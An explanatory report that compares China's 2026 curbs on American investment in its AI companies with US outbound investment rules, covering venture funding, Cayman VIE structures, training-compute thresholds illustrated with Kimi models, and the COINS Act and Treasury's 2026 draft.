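# China's 2026 controls on US investment in its AI companies, compared with US outbound investment restrictions

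## How American money reaches Chinese AI companies

American investors have financed Chinese technology companies for more than two decades, through venture capital funds and shares in Cayman Islands holding companies. Both governments now restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program has banned some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and required investors to report others. China examines foreign investment under a security review procedure in force since January 2021. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had gone further and told leading AI companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. In May, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency that hosts the security review office, denied that it had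 ever required technology companies to turn away foreign investment.

These measures differ in legal standing. Part 850, the regulations behind the American programme, is published and binding. Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act), but Part 850 stays in force until Treasury issues new rules, as Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) explains. Treasury's draft of those rules, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), is open for comment until 7 December 2026 and is not yet binding. The April 2026 guidance that Bloomberg described has no public text, so outsiders know it only from press reports.

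### Venture funds

A young company not listed on a stock exchange usually raises money from venture capital funds. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), a fund's general partner, typically tied to a venture capital firm, raises the money, invests it and manages the fund. The limited partners commit the capital and have only a limited role in investing it.

Suppose a university endowment commits $20 million to a $400 million fund, and the fund buys stakes in thirty startups, including an AI company in Beijing. The endowment owns 5% of the fund but no shares in the Beijing company. It had no say in choosing the company and may have first learned of it from a quarterly report.

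Venture fund managers commonly charge a 2% annual management fee and keep 20% of the profits. They expect some of their companies to fail and count on a few to return 5, 10 or 20 times the investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Venture Capital Operations and Regulation* (2023). Because these returns take time, venture funds typically last at least ten years. A fund that bought a stake in a Chinese startup in 2019 may well still hold it, subject to rules written after the purchase.

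A fund's nationality can also be unclear. A manager in California may invest money from the Gulf, and a manager in Hong Kong may invest money from American pension funds. Anyone drafting a rule on "American investment" has to decide whether to count the nationality of the manager, the limited partners, or both.

### Where the money enters and leaves

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors, so the cash goes to the company. Rounds start with a "seed" round and continue through Series A, Series B and so on, usually at a rising valuation. The valuation determines how much of the company the money buys. In the SEC's example, an investor who puts in $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million before the new money gets 20% of the company. If the $1 million already includes the new money, the share is 25%.

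Venture investors usually take preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being paid first if the company is sold and sometimes a say in who sits on the board. They also tend to get involved in running the business, so a startup that accepts a venture fund's money often gets advice and contacts too.

In a secondary sale, an existing holder, such as an early employee or a fund near the end of its life, sells shares to a new investor. *The rise of venture capital secondaries*, from the Swiss business school IMD, contrasts this with a financing in which the company issues new shares. The company receives no money from a secondary sale, but it can benefit indirectly because investors are more willing to fund a startup when they expect to be able to sell their stake later. To keep their legal status as venture funds under American law, ordinary venture funds can generally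 hold no more than 20% of their capital in secondary shares and other "non-qualifying" investments.

In an acquisition, the buyer pays the shareholders and takes over the company, including its staff and technology, which ends the investors' involvement. Manus, an AI agent startup founded in Beijing, raised a funding round that included the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. The NDRC ordered the parties to undo the sale in April 2026. Gordon (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that backers such as Tencent and the investment firm HongShan had already received their share of the proceeds by then.

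A stock market listing is the other usual way for investors to sell their shares, and it also lets new investors put money into the company. The model developer MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, selling about 33.6 million new shares at HK$165 each. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the net proceeds at HK$5.29 billion and assigns half to computing infrastructure for model research. The earlier investors could not sell their shares that day. Two of them, the games company miHoYo with 5.7% of the shares and the investment firm IDG with 2.5%, had agreed to hold theirs until 8 July 2026, and the founders until January 2027. Once a company has listed, investors trade its shares with each other on the exchange, and the company receives none of the money, as in a secondary sale.

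### The holding company in the Cayman Islands

An American fund that "invests in a Chinese AI company" often buys no shares in any company in China. It buys shares in an offshore parent. Most major Chinese technology companies have such a parent, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all have theirs in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. Winston & Strawn's *Understanding China’s Variable Interest Entities*, by an American law firm, sets out the upper part of the usual chain, and SEC staff describe the lower part in the SEC's *U.S.-Listed Companies Operating Chinese Businesses Through a VIE Structure*:

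1. Each founder sets up a company in the British Virgin Islands.
2. Those companies become the first shareholders of a Cayman Islands company, which takes in the foreign investors' money.
3. The Cayman company sets up a holding company in Hong Kong.
4. A subsidiary in mainland China, under the offshore parent, signs a set of contracts with the business that has the staff, the licences and the customers.
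5. That business remains, on paper, the property of Chinese citizens.

The contracts at the fourth step substitute for ownership. They typically include powers of attorney, pledges of the owners' shares and exclusive service agreements, which together are meant to give the offshore parent control of the Chinese business and a claim on its profits. Accountants call a business controlled this way a variable interest entity, or VIE. The parent includes the VIE's results in its own accounts, as it would a subsidiary's.

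Founders use this structure because Chinese law limits or forbids foreign ownership in some industries, including telecommunications. The web portal Sina pioneered it for its American listing in 2000, and Alibaba and many others followed, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026). Businesses that use the structure tell local regulators that Chinese residents own them entirely, while international accounting standards treat the contracts as equivalent to equity, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Chinese Firms Access Foreign Capital in International Tax Havens* (2023), a summary of research by Clayton, Coppola and colleagues.

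For example, most of the money invested in Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, does not appear in its mainland shareholding. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, holds about 79% of the mainland entity, while investors including Alibaba, Tencent and HongShan have put in more than $2.2 billion offshore, according to Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026).

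"Red chip" is a market term for a company with Chinese operations and an offshore parent, though usage varies. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* uses it for parents that hold their Chinese assets through equity. Caixin uses it more broadly, both for parents that own their Chinese business directly, which is allowed in industries open to foreigners, and for parents that rely on contracts. The broader sense suits AI companies better because several leading developers have used contracts, and it is not settled whether China's limits on foreign ownership cover generative AI.

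The offshore parent removed most of the obstacles to investing in dollars. Investors bought new shares in a Cayman company, and because the founders had British Virgin Islands companies, no one had to change a registration in China each time a new investor came in. The Cayman company could issue preferred stock to funds, options to staff and shares with extra votes to founders. MiniMax has two classes of shares, one of which gives founders extra votes, and before its listing it had granted options priced in US dollars to 392 people. The Cayman company could later list in New York or Hong Kong, which gave the funds a way to sell their shares.

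Clayton, Coppola and colleagues found that in 2020 roughly 70% of foreign portfolio investment in Chinese equity went through tax havens, chiefly the Cayman Islands. That figure includes stakes in large listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, so it reflects foreign holdings of Chinese shares in general better than it reflects venture capital.

The contracts are the structure's weak point. If the Chinese owners break them, the foreign shareholders will probably have to seek a remedy under Chinese law, and the SEC's staff warn that the Chinese government has never expressly accepted the structure as a legal way around its ownership limits. The government could declare the contracts invalid at any time. In July 2021 it banned foreign investment in education companies through VIEs, and in 2026 its securities regulator has been pressing companies to move their parent companies to China.

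Registering in the Cayman Islands does not exempt a company from either government's rules. The US rules, Part 850, can cover an offshore parent if Chinese businesses doing the kinds of work the rules list account for at least half of its revenue or of certain other financial measures. China applied its security review to Manus after the company had moved its office to Singapore.

### Outbound controls and inbound review

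An outbound investment control restricts what a government's own investors may put into foreign companies. An inbound investment review examines foreign investment in companies the government regards as domestic. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts inbound reviews, examining foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. So does the NDRC's office for foreign investment security review, which announced the Manus decision, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

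Many countries review inbound investment, but fewer control outbound investment. By January 2025, for example, the European Commission had only recommended that member states review their companies' outbound investments in chips, AI and quantum technology. In *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, Wiseman and Tang (2026) trace the American programme to a 2023 executive order and say the government's purpose is to deny China investments that could help its military.

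When a California fund buys shares in a Beijing AI company, the purchase is outbound investment for the United States and inbound investment for China, and either government can block it on its own. The American programme applies to US persons and the foreign entities they control, so Treasury does not restrict the same purchase by a French or Emirati fund with no American involvement. China's inbound review is tied to the company receiving the investment, so it can cover buyers from any country and can still apply after the founders have left.

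### Training compute

The American rules sort AI companies partly by the size of the models they develop, as measured by training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the form computers use for fractions. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with the FLOP, measures how fast a chip works.

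One way to get the total is from the hardware. If 1,000 chips each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), the run takes roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Another is from the model. A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens comes out at 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many recent models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N counts just the active ones.

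An investor cannot determine the number from a finished model, so it has to come from the company or from an estimate like these, which still requires the company's figures for chips or training data.

### Chronology

- **9 August 2023:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order to restrict American investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies.
- **2 January 2025:** The Outbound Investment Security Program takes effect.
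- **18 December 2025:** President Donald Trump signs the COINS Act into law as part of the annual defence bill.
- **December 2025:** Meta announces that it is buying Manus.
- **Late April 2026:** Bloomberg reports that Chinese regulators have told AI companies to refuse American capital unless the government approves it.
- **27 April 2026:** The NDRC's review office prohibits the foreign acquisition of Manus and orders the parties to undo it.
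- **May 2026:** The NDRC denies ever having required technology firms to refuse foreign investment.
- **22 October 2026:** Treasury proposes regulations to carry out the COINS Act.

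## How the American rules in force treat an AI investment

On 9 August 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which declared a national emergency over China's development of technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber uses. The declaration let him act without a new law from Congress, using powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also underlies many American sanctions. The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only "country of concern" and directed the Treasury to write the detailed rules.

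Treasury took fifteen months to turn the order into final rules. The outline it published on the day of the order drew 60 comment letters, and the full draft in mid-2024 drew over 40 more. The final text, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), appeared on 15 November 2024 and took effect on 2 January 2025 as Part 850. Treasury had considered covering whole sectors, such as everything in AI regardless of its use, but it listed particular activities instead because the broader rule would have cost American investors and the wider economy much more. An American fund may therefore invest in a Chinese AI company whose work is not on the list, and much of the investor's effort goes into finding out whether the company's work is listed.

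Investors cannot submit a transaction to Treasury for clearance or obtain an advisory opinion, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024). They apply the test themselves and bear the risk of getting it wrong.

### The investor

Part 850 applies to "U.S. persons": American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, entities organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Chinese citizen who invests while living in San Francisco counts as a US person.

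The US rules also cover foreign entities that Americans control. A US person controls a foreign entity by holding more than half of its votes or its board's votes, by being its general partner, or by being the investment adviser to a fund. The last test covers many venture funds. If a California firm manages a fund registered in the Cayman Islands, the fund is a controlled foreign entity even if all its money comes from the Gulf. The California firm must report the fund's notifiable deals as though they were its own, and must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent deals that would be prohibited for an American. Treasury judges those steps by factors such as written agreements, staff training, internal controls and audits.

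An American who works for a foreign fund has a narrower duty. A US citizen who is a partner at a Hong Kong firm, for example, may not use that position to direct or approve a deal that the rules would prohibit an American from making. The partner can avoid a violation by taking no part in the decision, the documents or the negotiations with the company, and the firm can then go ahead with the deal.

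### The company

The company receiving the money has to be a "covered foreign person". The simplest case is a Chinese person or company that does work that Treasury has listed. A company is Chinese for this purpose if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, is organised under Chinese law, or answers to the Chinese government's control. It is also Chinese if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board votes. So a startup that moves its office and registration to Singapore is still covered if Chinese citizens own 60% of it, unless enough of those owners are also American citizens or permanent residents.

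Most American money goes to a Cayman Islands parent, which the rules can cover in two ways. First, if its executives run it from Beijing, its principal place of business is in China, so it counts as a Chinese company despite its registration. Second, a parent is covered if more than 50% of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses comes from or through Chinese companies doing listed work, counting only those that account for at least $50,000. The parent must also have some tie to these companies, and Treasury's definition includes a contractual power to direct their management. Variable interest entity contracts give an offshore parent that kind of power, so it can be covered even if it owns no shares in the Chinese business.

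Including operating expenses matters for young AI companies, which may have almost no revenue. A Cayman parent with no sales is covered if a Beijing laboratory that trains large models accounts for most of its group's spending.

### The deal

Six kinds of deal count as covered transactions:

- buying shares in a covered foreign person, or an interest that can convert into shares;
- lending to one on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of profits or the right to appoint directors;
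- converting an interest into shares, if the investor acquired the interest on or after 2 January 2025;
- acquiring or developing operations, land or other assets in China that will create a covered foreign person or bring a Chinese company into listed work;
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner to do listed work, wherever the venture is;
- becoming a limited partner in a foreign fund that the investor knows will probably invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, if the fund then makes an investment that would be covered for an American.

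The first item covers any acquisition of shares by an American, whether in a funding round or a secondary sale. Holding or selling shares is not a covered transaction. A fund that bought into a Beijing startup in 2019 can keep its stake indefinitely, but it has to apply the test again if it puts more money into the next round.

Early investors often buy notes that convert into shares in a later funding round. Under Part 850, the purchase and the conversion can be separate covered transactions, so one investment may need two notices. Treasury considered covering only the purchase, which would have meant less paperwork, but it wanted to see how often investors convert.

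### The AI work

Treasury defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, together with any software that runs on one. Whether the rules cover a system depends on its purpose or the amount of computation used to train it. If one system meets a criterion, the rules cover the whole company.

| What the company develops | An American investment is |
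|---|---|
| A system designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use | Prohibited |
| A system whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Prohibited |
| A system whose training took more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, using primarily biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Any other system designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Notifiable |
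| A system that the company intends for cybersecurity applications, digital forensics tools, penetration testing tools or the control of robots | Notifiable |
| Any other system whose training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Notifiable |
| None of these | Neither, as far as AI is concerned |

The regulation's examples of military use include weapons targeting, combat simulation, weapons design, military decision-making and the logistics of combat systems. For intelligence and surveillance, it mentions features such as image recognition, location tracking and the mining of text, audio or video. Many commercial products have those features too, but a product falls into this category only if it is designed or intended for government intelligence or mass surveillance.

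The prohibited and notifiable versions of these uses differ only slightly. A deal is notifiable if the developer designed the system partly for military use, but prohibited if the developer also intends that use. A company that designs a product for a customer usually intends the customer to use it, so an investor who finds a military purpose in the design documents would be unwise to assume that a notice is enough.

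The compute thresholds count any kind of computational operation, integer or floating-point, so training in a less precise number format does not lower the total. The notice threshold is low for a language model. At about six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens just passes 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The prohibition threshold is a hundred times higher. The order requires Treasury to review both thresholds periodically, and Treasury can change them by public notice.

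Many AI startups build products on other companies' models instead of training large models of their own. Under Part 850, using another developer's model does not count as developing it. A startup develops a model only if it does something like design or substantively modify it. This matters for a company like Manus, to the extent that its product runs on other companies' models. Fine-tuning a third party's model purely for internal, non-commercial use does not count as development either, unless the use is one of several sensitive ones, such as military work or controlling robots.

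Finally, Americans may not make a covered investment in a company that does any work listed in the rules and appears on certain US government blacklists, even if the deal would otherwise only require notification. These blacklists include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. A covered investment in a blacklisted developer with a 10<sup>23</sup> model is therefore prohibited, as it would be for a developer with a 10<sup>25</sup> model that is not blacklisted.

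### Kimi K2 as an example

Suppose that a Californian fund had wanted to buy new shares in Moonshot AI in the summer of 2025, when its latest model was Kimi K2. The fund is a US person and Moonshot is a Chinese AI developer, so the question is what its models are. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates only about 32 billion of them for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives

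6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

This total is about thirty times the notice threshold and less than a third of the prohibition threshold, so on compute alone the investment requires notice but is not prohibited. The total also exceeds the stricter prohibition threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> for models trained on biological data, but that threshold does not apply because the training data consisted of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge.

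The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from text. Moonshot also trained K2 with reinforcement learning and used another language model to rephrase some of the training data. The threshold's wording does not specify whether the rephrasing counts. These omissions hardly matter for K2, because the extra work would have to take more than twice as much computation as pre-training to bring the total to 10<sup>25</sup>.

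Someone who mistakenly put all 1.04 trillion parameters into the formula would get 9.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and conclude that the law prohibited the deal.

If Moonshot intended K2 or any of its other systems for military or government intelligence use, the investment would be prohibited regardless of how much compute was used in training. Intending to sell K2 for cybersecurity work wouldn't change the deal's status, since it is notifiable anyway. The fund therefore has to ask about Moonshot's customers and plans as well as its training runs.

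The investor would also have to repeat the calculation at the next funding round. In July 2026, Moonshot announced a larger model, Kimi K3, which activates 104 billion parameters per token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. At that size, pre-training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations at about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot had used the same 15.5 trillion tokens as for K2, the total would be 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, only 3% below the prohibition threshold. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token is too rough to rely on this close to the threshold, and the computation spent after pre-training could decide whether an American may invest.

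### Exceptions

A deal that meets every part of the test may still be exempt, and the widest exception is for publicly traded securities. An American can buy MiniMax shares on the Hong Kong exchange without telling Treasury, even if a private purchase would be notifiable or prohibited because of MiniMax's models. The exception covers securities traded on exchanges in any country or over the counter. It also covers mutual funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds registered with the SEC, and derivatives that give no right to acquire shares.

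The exception for publicly traded shares fits the executive order's focus on the help and prestige that investors can bring along with their money, since someone who buys a few shares on an exchange brings neither. For the same reason, an investor loses the exception if the purchase comes with rights beyond standard minority protections. Those protections include a veto over the sale of the whole company and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution, but not a seat on the board.

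When an American venture fund invests in a Beijing AI company, the fund is responsible for reporting the deal or staying out of it. A limited partner, such as an endowment with $20 million in the fund, has nothing to file, because Part 850 does not treat limited partners as indirect buyers of the shares their fund buys.

If the fund is foreign, the endowment's own commitment may be a covered transaction. A commitment of no more than $2 million is exempt, but the endowment has $20 million to invest. It can instead get a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use its money for deals that would be prohibited or notifiable for an American. The fund's manager can then put only other investors' money into such deals. Treasury's draft rules offered a choice between a $1 million limit and a more complicated test based on the limited partner's rights and its share of the fund. The final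 rules raised the dollar limit and made the contractual assurance the alternative to it.

Another exception lets an American company buy out all the Chinese owners of an AI developer, as long as the developer is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. To meet that condition, the buyer also has to move the business out of China, because a company headquartered in Beijing counts as Chinese under the rules whoever owns it.

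Part 850 also exempts payments under binding commitments that investors made before 2 January 2025, and shares or options that employees receive as pay. Treasury can exempt deals with people from countries that address similar risks through their own measures. It can also exempt a single deal that it finds to be in the national interest, and it can attach conditions. This last exemption is the closest thing to permission in the rules, but the investor has to argue that the deal serves the United States. A fund cannot use it just to find out whether the rules apply.

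### What the investor has to find out

Most of these duties depend on what the investor knew at the time. For example, a fund violates the prohibition on buying shares only if it knew that the company was a covered foreign person. But "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that it was, or having "reason to know". Treasury may decide that an investor had reason to know whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed, even if the investor never made one.

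Treasury judges an inquiry by the investor's questions, the contractual assurances it obtained or sought, and its use of public information and commercial databases. It also considers whether the investor deliberately avoided finding out, and whether there were warning signs such as evasive answers. For an AI company, the obvious questions are how many operations were used to train each model, who the customers are, and what the intended uses are. If a founder refuses to give a token count, the fund invests anyway, and the model turns out to have passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the refusal counts against the fund.

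A contractual promise that no model exceeds the threshold is evidence that a fund made a proper inquiry, but the fund may have no way to check the promise. Treasury weighs all the circumstances, and the regulation does not guarantee that any particular set of questions will be enough. Treasury says it has published general guidance and answers to more than 50 frequently asked questions instead of advisory opinions.

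### Notices and penalties

The investor must file notice of a notifiable deal within 30 days after completion. The filing must include the commercial reason for the deal, its value, the investor's resulting stake and board seats, and the listed work the company does. It must also include the names of the company's officers and directors and a description of its known customers and their uses. The investor must keep supporting documents, including pitch decks and side letters, for ten years.

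After an investor files a notice, Treasury may ask questions or send only an electronic acknowledgement. The money has usually changed hands by then, so the notice informs the government about a deal but usually doesn't let it review the deal beforehand. An investor who learns only after closing that a deal was covered has 30 days from learning this to report it. This applies to prohibited deals too, and even if the investor reports one, Treasury can still find that the investor should have known all along.

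The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The statute set the fixed sum at $250,000, and it rises with inflation. It was $377,700 for 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025), which made twice the transaction value the higher limit for any deal above about $189,000. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited investment. It takes voluntary disclosure into account, but generally not if it already knew about the conduct from someone else.

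### The record so far

In its October 2026 proposal for new rules under the COINS Act, the U.S. Treasury reported that it had received about 100 notifications in about 21 months. They concerned chips and AI, because the rules prohibit all the listed quantum activities rather than requiring notification. The filers included venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual investors.

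That is a small number compared with Treasury's estimate when it issued Part 850. To calculate the rules' maximum cost, Treasury assumed 318 notifications a year, or more than 550 over 21 months. It expected the true figure to be lower, so the gap does not show that investors are ignoring the rules. Some may have given up on Chinese AI companies, some may have kept to work below the thresholds, and some may have failed to file. The count does not distinguish between these explanations. It is also of little use for judging the prohibition, because a fund that drops a prohibited deal has nothing to report.

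Treasury has fined at least one investor for failing to report an AI investment. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund put about $92,478 into Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix, which develops AI for robots. The fund was a subsidiary of Amidi, LLC, the American parent of the startup investor Plug and Play Tech Center, so Amidi had until 19 May to notify Treasury. It did not. Treasury found the deal through routine market monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Treasury imposed the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026).

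Treasury fined the investor for not filing the notice. It did not accuse Noematrix of wrongdoing, treat the investment as prohibited, or explain how it set the amount, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (方, 2026). The fine was more than twice the investment, so only the fixed maximum could have allowed it. It was a little over half of that maximum at the 2025 level.

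Model size may also matter little for a company like Noematrix, because robot control is a listed use, which makes a deal notifiable even if the company's models are tiny. Diaz Trade Law's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) points out that Part 850 has no general minimum investment below which an investor can skip the notice. A fund that makes many small investments in Chinese robotics startups therefore has to run the whole test for each one.

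## What the COINS Act and Treasury's October 2026 proposal would change

Part 850 depends on an emergency that President Biden declared, and any later president could end that emergency without asking Congress. The COINS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, gives the programme a basis in ordinary law by adding a title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also underlies CFIUS's reviews. A future president could still loosen the rules, but only Congress could repeal the requirement to have them. The whole COINS Act lapses after seven years, in December 2032, according to CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, which reproduces parts of the Act.

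Members of Congress started work on the bill before Treasury finished Part 850. Early versions, including the FIGHT China Act, used definitions from Treasury drafts that Treasury later revised, according to the law firm Covington (2025). In February 2025, the administration used its America First Investment Policy to tell Treasury to consider extending the restrictions to biotechnology, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

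### What Congress enacted

The Act requires Treasury to make investors report certain deals and allows it to ban others. It names five sectors. Part 850 already covers three of them, chips, AI and quantum technology, and the Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Treasury sets the technical limits that determine which investments in each sector are banned and which must be reported, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a reprint of the department's announcement. So Congress left Treasury to decide how much investment in Chinese AI developers to ban. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Treasury can also add sectors whose technology supports military, surveillance or cyber capabilities, after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments.

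Part 850 covers only China. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela while it remains under Nicolás Maduro's government, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Treasury says Venezuela does not currently meet the definition, according to Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026).

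The COINS Act adds a duty for Americans who work for foreign investors. Under Part 850, an American partner at a Hong Kong firm only has to stay out of the firm's prohibited deals. The Act also requires Americans to report notifiable deals they "knowingly directed", according to O'Melveny's *New Law Refines Scope of Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025). The partner would have to file personally, even though the foreign firm has no duty to file.

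Congress also added two new exceptions. One covers underwriting, in which an investment bank briefly buys a company's new shares to resell them to investors. According to Covington, Treasury considered and rejected this exception when it wrote Part 850. The other exempts very small deals and leaves Treasury to set the size limit.

The Act also gives investors a limited way to ask Treasury about a deal in advance. The text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires Treasury to set up a process for giving "non-binding feedback" on whether a transaction would involve a prohibited technology. Treasury can answer the investor confidentially or publish anonymised guidance for everyone, and it can limit frivolous requests. Because the answer is non-binding, a favourable reply would be good evidence that the investor had inquired, but no guarantee against a penalty. The law firm Skadden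 expects the process to be "narrow and limited" (*US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026).

The Act also allows Treasury to publish a database of covered companies. An investor who found a startup in the database would know that the investment was prohibited or had to be reported to Treasury. A startup's absence would be much weaker evidence that it wasn't covered, particularly if it had only just begun to train models.

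A separate part of the Act lets the president sanction individual Chinese companies under the emergency powers used for other American sanctions. The president could forbid Americans to invest in a company or to buy significant amounts of its shares or debt. Only companies that knowingly have significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors can be sanctioned this way. A developer of consumer chatbots would normally be exempt, but a company that sells face recognition to the police might be covered. The sanctions provisions in CustomsMobile's copy of the Act contain exceptions for intelligence work and official government business but none for exchange-traded shares. A sanction could therefore stop Americans from buying a company's stock in Hong Kong, which Part 850 does not restrict.

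The president does not have to use these powers but must report to Congress by 18 December 2026, and every year after that, on whether any company on Treasury's existing list of Chinese military-industrial companies meets the definition.

How much of this Treasury can enforce depends on staff and money. The Act authorises up to $150 million a year for two years, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately. In January 2026 Skadden put Treasury's request for the programme at less than $10 million, with permission to hire seven people. Treasury needs staff to monitor the market, which is how it found the unreported Noematrix investment.

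### A ban on investing in AI developers

The Act gave Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue final rules. Treasury published its draft on 22 October 2026. The draft would replace Part 850 with a new Part 851 and treat AI far more strictly than the current rules do.

Part 850 sorts AI companies by the purpose of their systems and the amount of computation used to train them. The draft drops both criteria. Americans could not make a covered investment in any covered foreign person that develops a "super intelligence system", or "SI system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Investors would lose the option of making a deal and then reporting it.

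Treasury's draft uses "super intelligence" where Part 850 has "AI system" because, as Stan reports, an executive order of 29 September 2026 renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The name is misleading, since most writing about AI uses it for a system far more capable than any human, while the draft sets no threshold of ability or size. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, an analysis by a research firm that specialises in China, says the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

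The change matters least for the largest developers, which Americans already may not fund, and most for small ones:

| What the Chinese company develops | Part 850 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A language model above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A language model the size of Kimi K2, for general use | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Small models that control robots, as Noematrix does | Notifiable | Prohibited |
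| A small model that sorts holiday photographs | Neither | Prohibited |

According to Rhodium Group, Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because the technology is changing too fast to identify advanced models with any single benchmark. Under the draft, a fund would no longer need a token count from Moonshot or have to determine whether Kimi K3 was 3% below a compute threshold.

The fund would instead have to establish whether a company develops any AI, as Chinese technology companies now often do. For example, a grocery delivery startup in Shanghai might train a small model to predict the next day's orders. Most people wouldn't call it an AI company, and Part 850 does not restrict investment in it. If the order predictor is an SI system and the startup developed it, the draft would bar American venture capital funds from investing in the company, not just in its AI work.

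Much therefore depends on the word "develops". Part 850 does not treat a company as a developer just for using another company's model. If Treasury keeps that approach, the ban would not cover a startup that buys a chatbot for its customer service. A startup that builds an agent on top of another company's model is harder to classify. It developed only the agent software, but by Rhodium Group's description that software is a system in its own right.

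A ban would also end the notices that now give Treasury information about these deals. Treasury would instead have to rely on its own monitoring, tips and investors who report their own violations.

Wiseman and Tang report that purchases of listed shares would remain exempt, so Americans could still buy MiniMax shares on the Hong Kong exchange. The draft is not retroactive, so a fund that already owns part of a Beijing developer could keep its stake. But once the new rules took effect, the fund could not buy into the developer's next funding round. If it held 5% and the developer sold new shares amounting to a fifth of the enlarged company, the fund's holding would fall to 4%, and each later round would reduce it further.

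The U.S. Treasury draft adds dates to the old regulations so that deals made while Part 850 applied would stay subject to it. An investor who failed to report a deal in 2025, for example, would still be liable under Part 850.

### Companies that leave China

The draft would also make it harder for a company to stop counting as Chinese under the rules. Once a startup has moved to Singapore, Part 850 covers it mainly on the basis of Chinese ownership or government control. According to Rhodium Group, the draft adds companies that any Chinese person, including a private citizen, can direct through votes, contracts or other means. A company would probably be covered if its founder had a Chinese passport and had sold down to 30% but still ran it under a shareholders' agreement.

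A second change would expand the definition of "principal place of business" to include the place where a company carries on its main activities, even if its official headquarters are elsewhere. A company with its registered office and chief executive in Singapore but 200 engineers in Wuhan would have trouble arguing that it was Singaporean.

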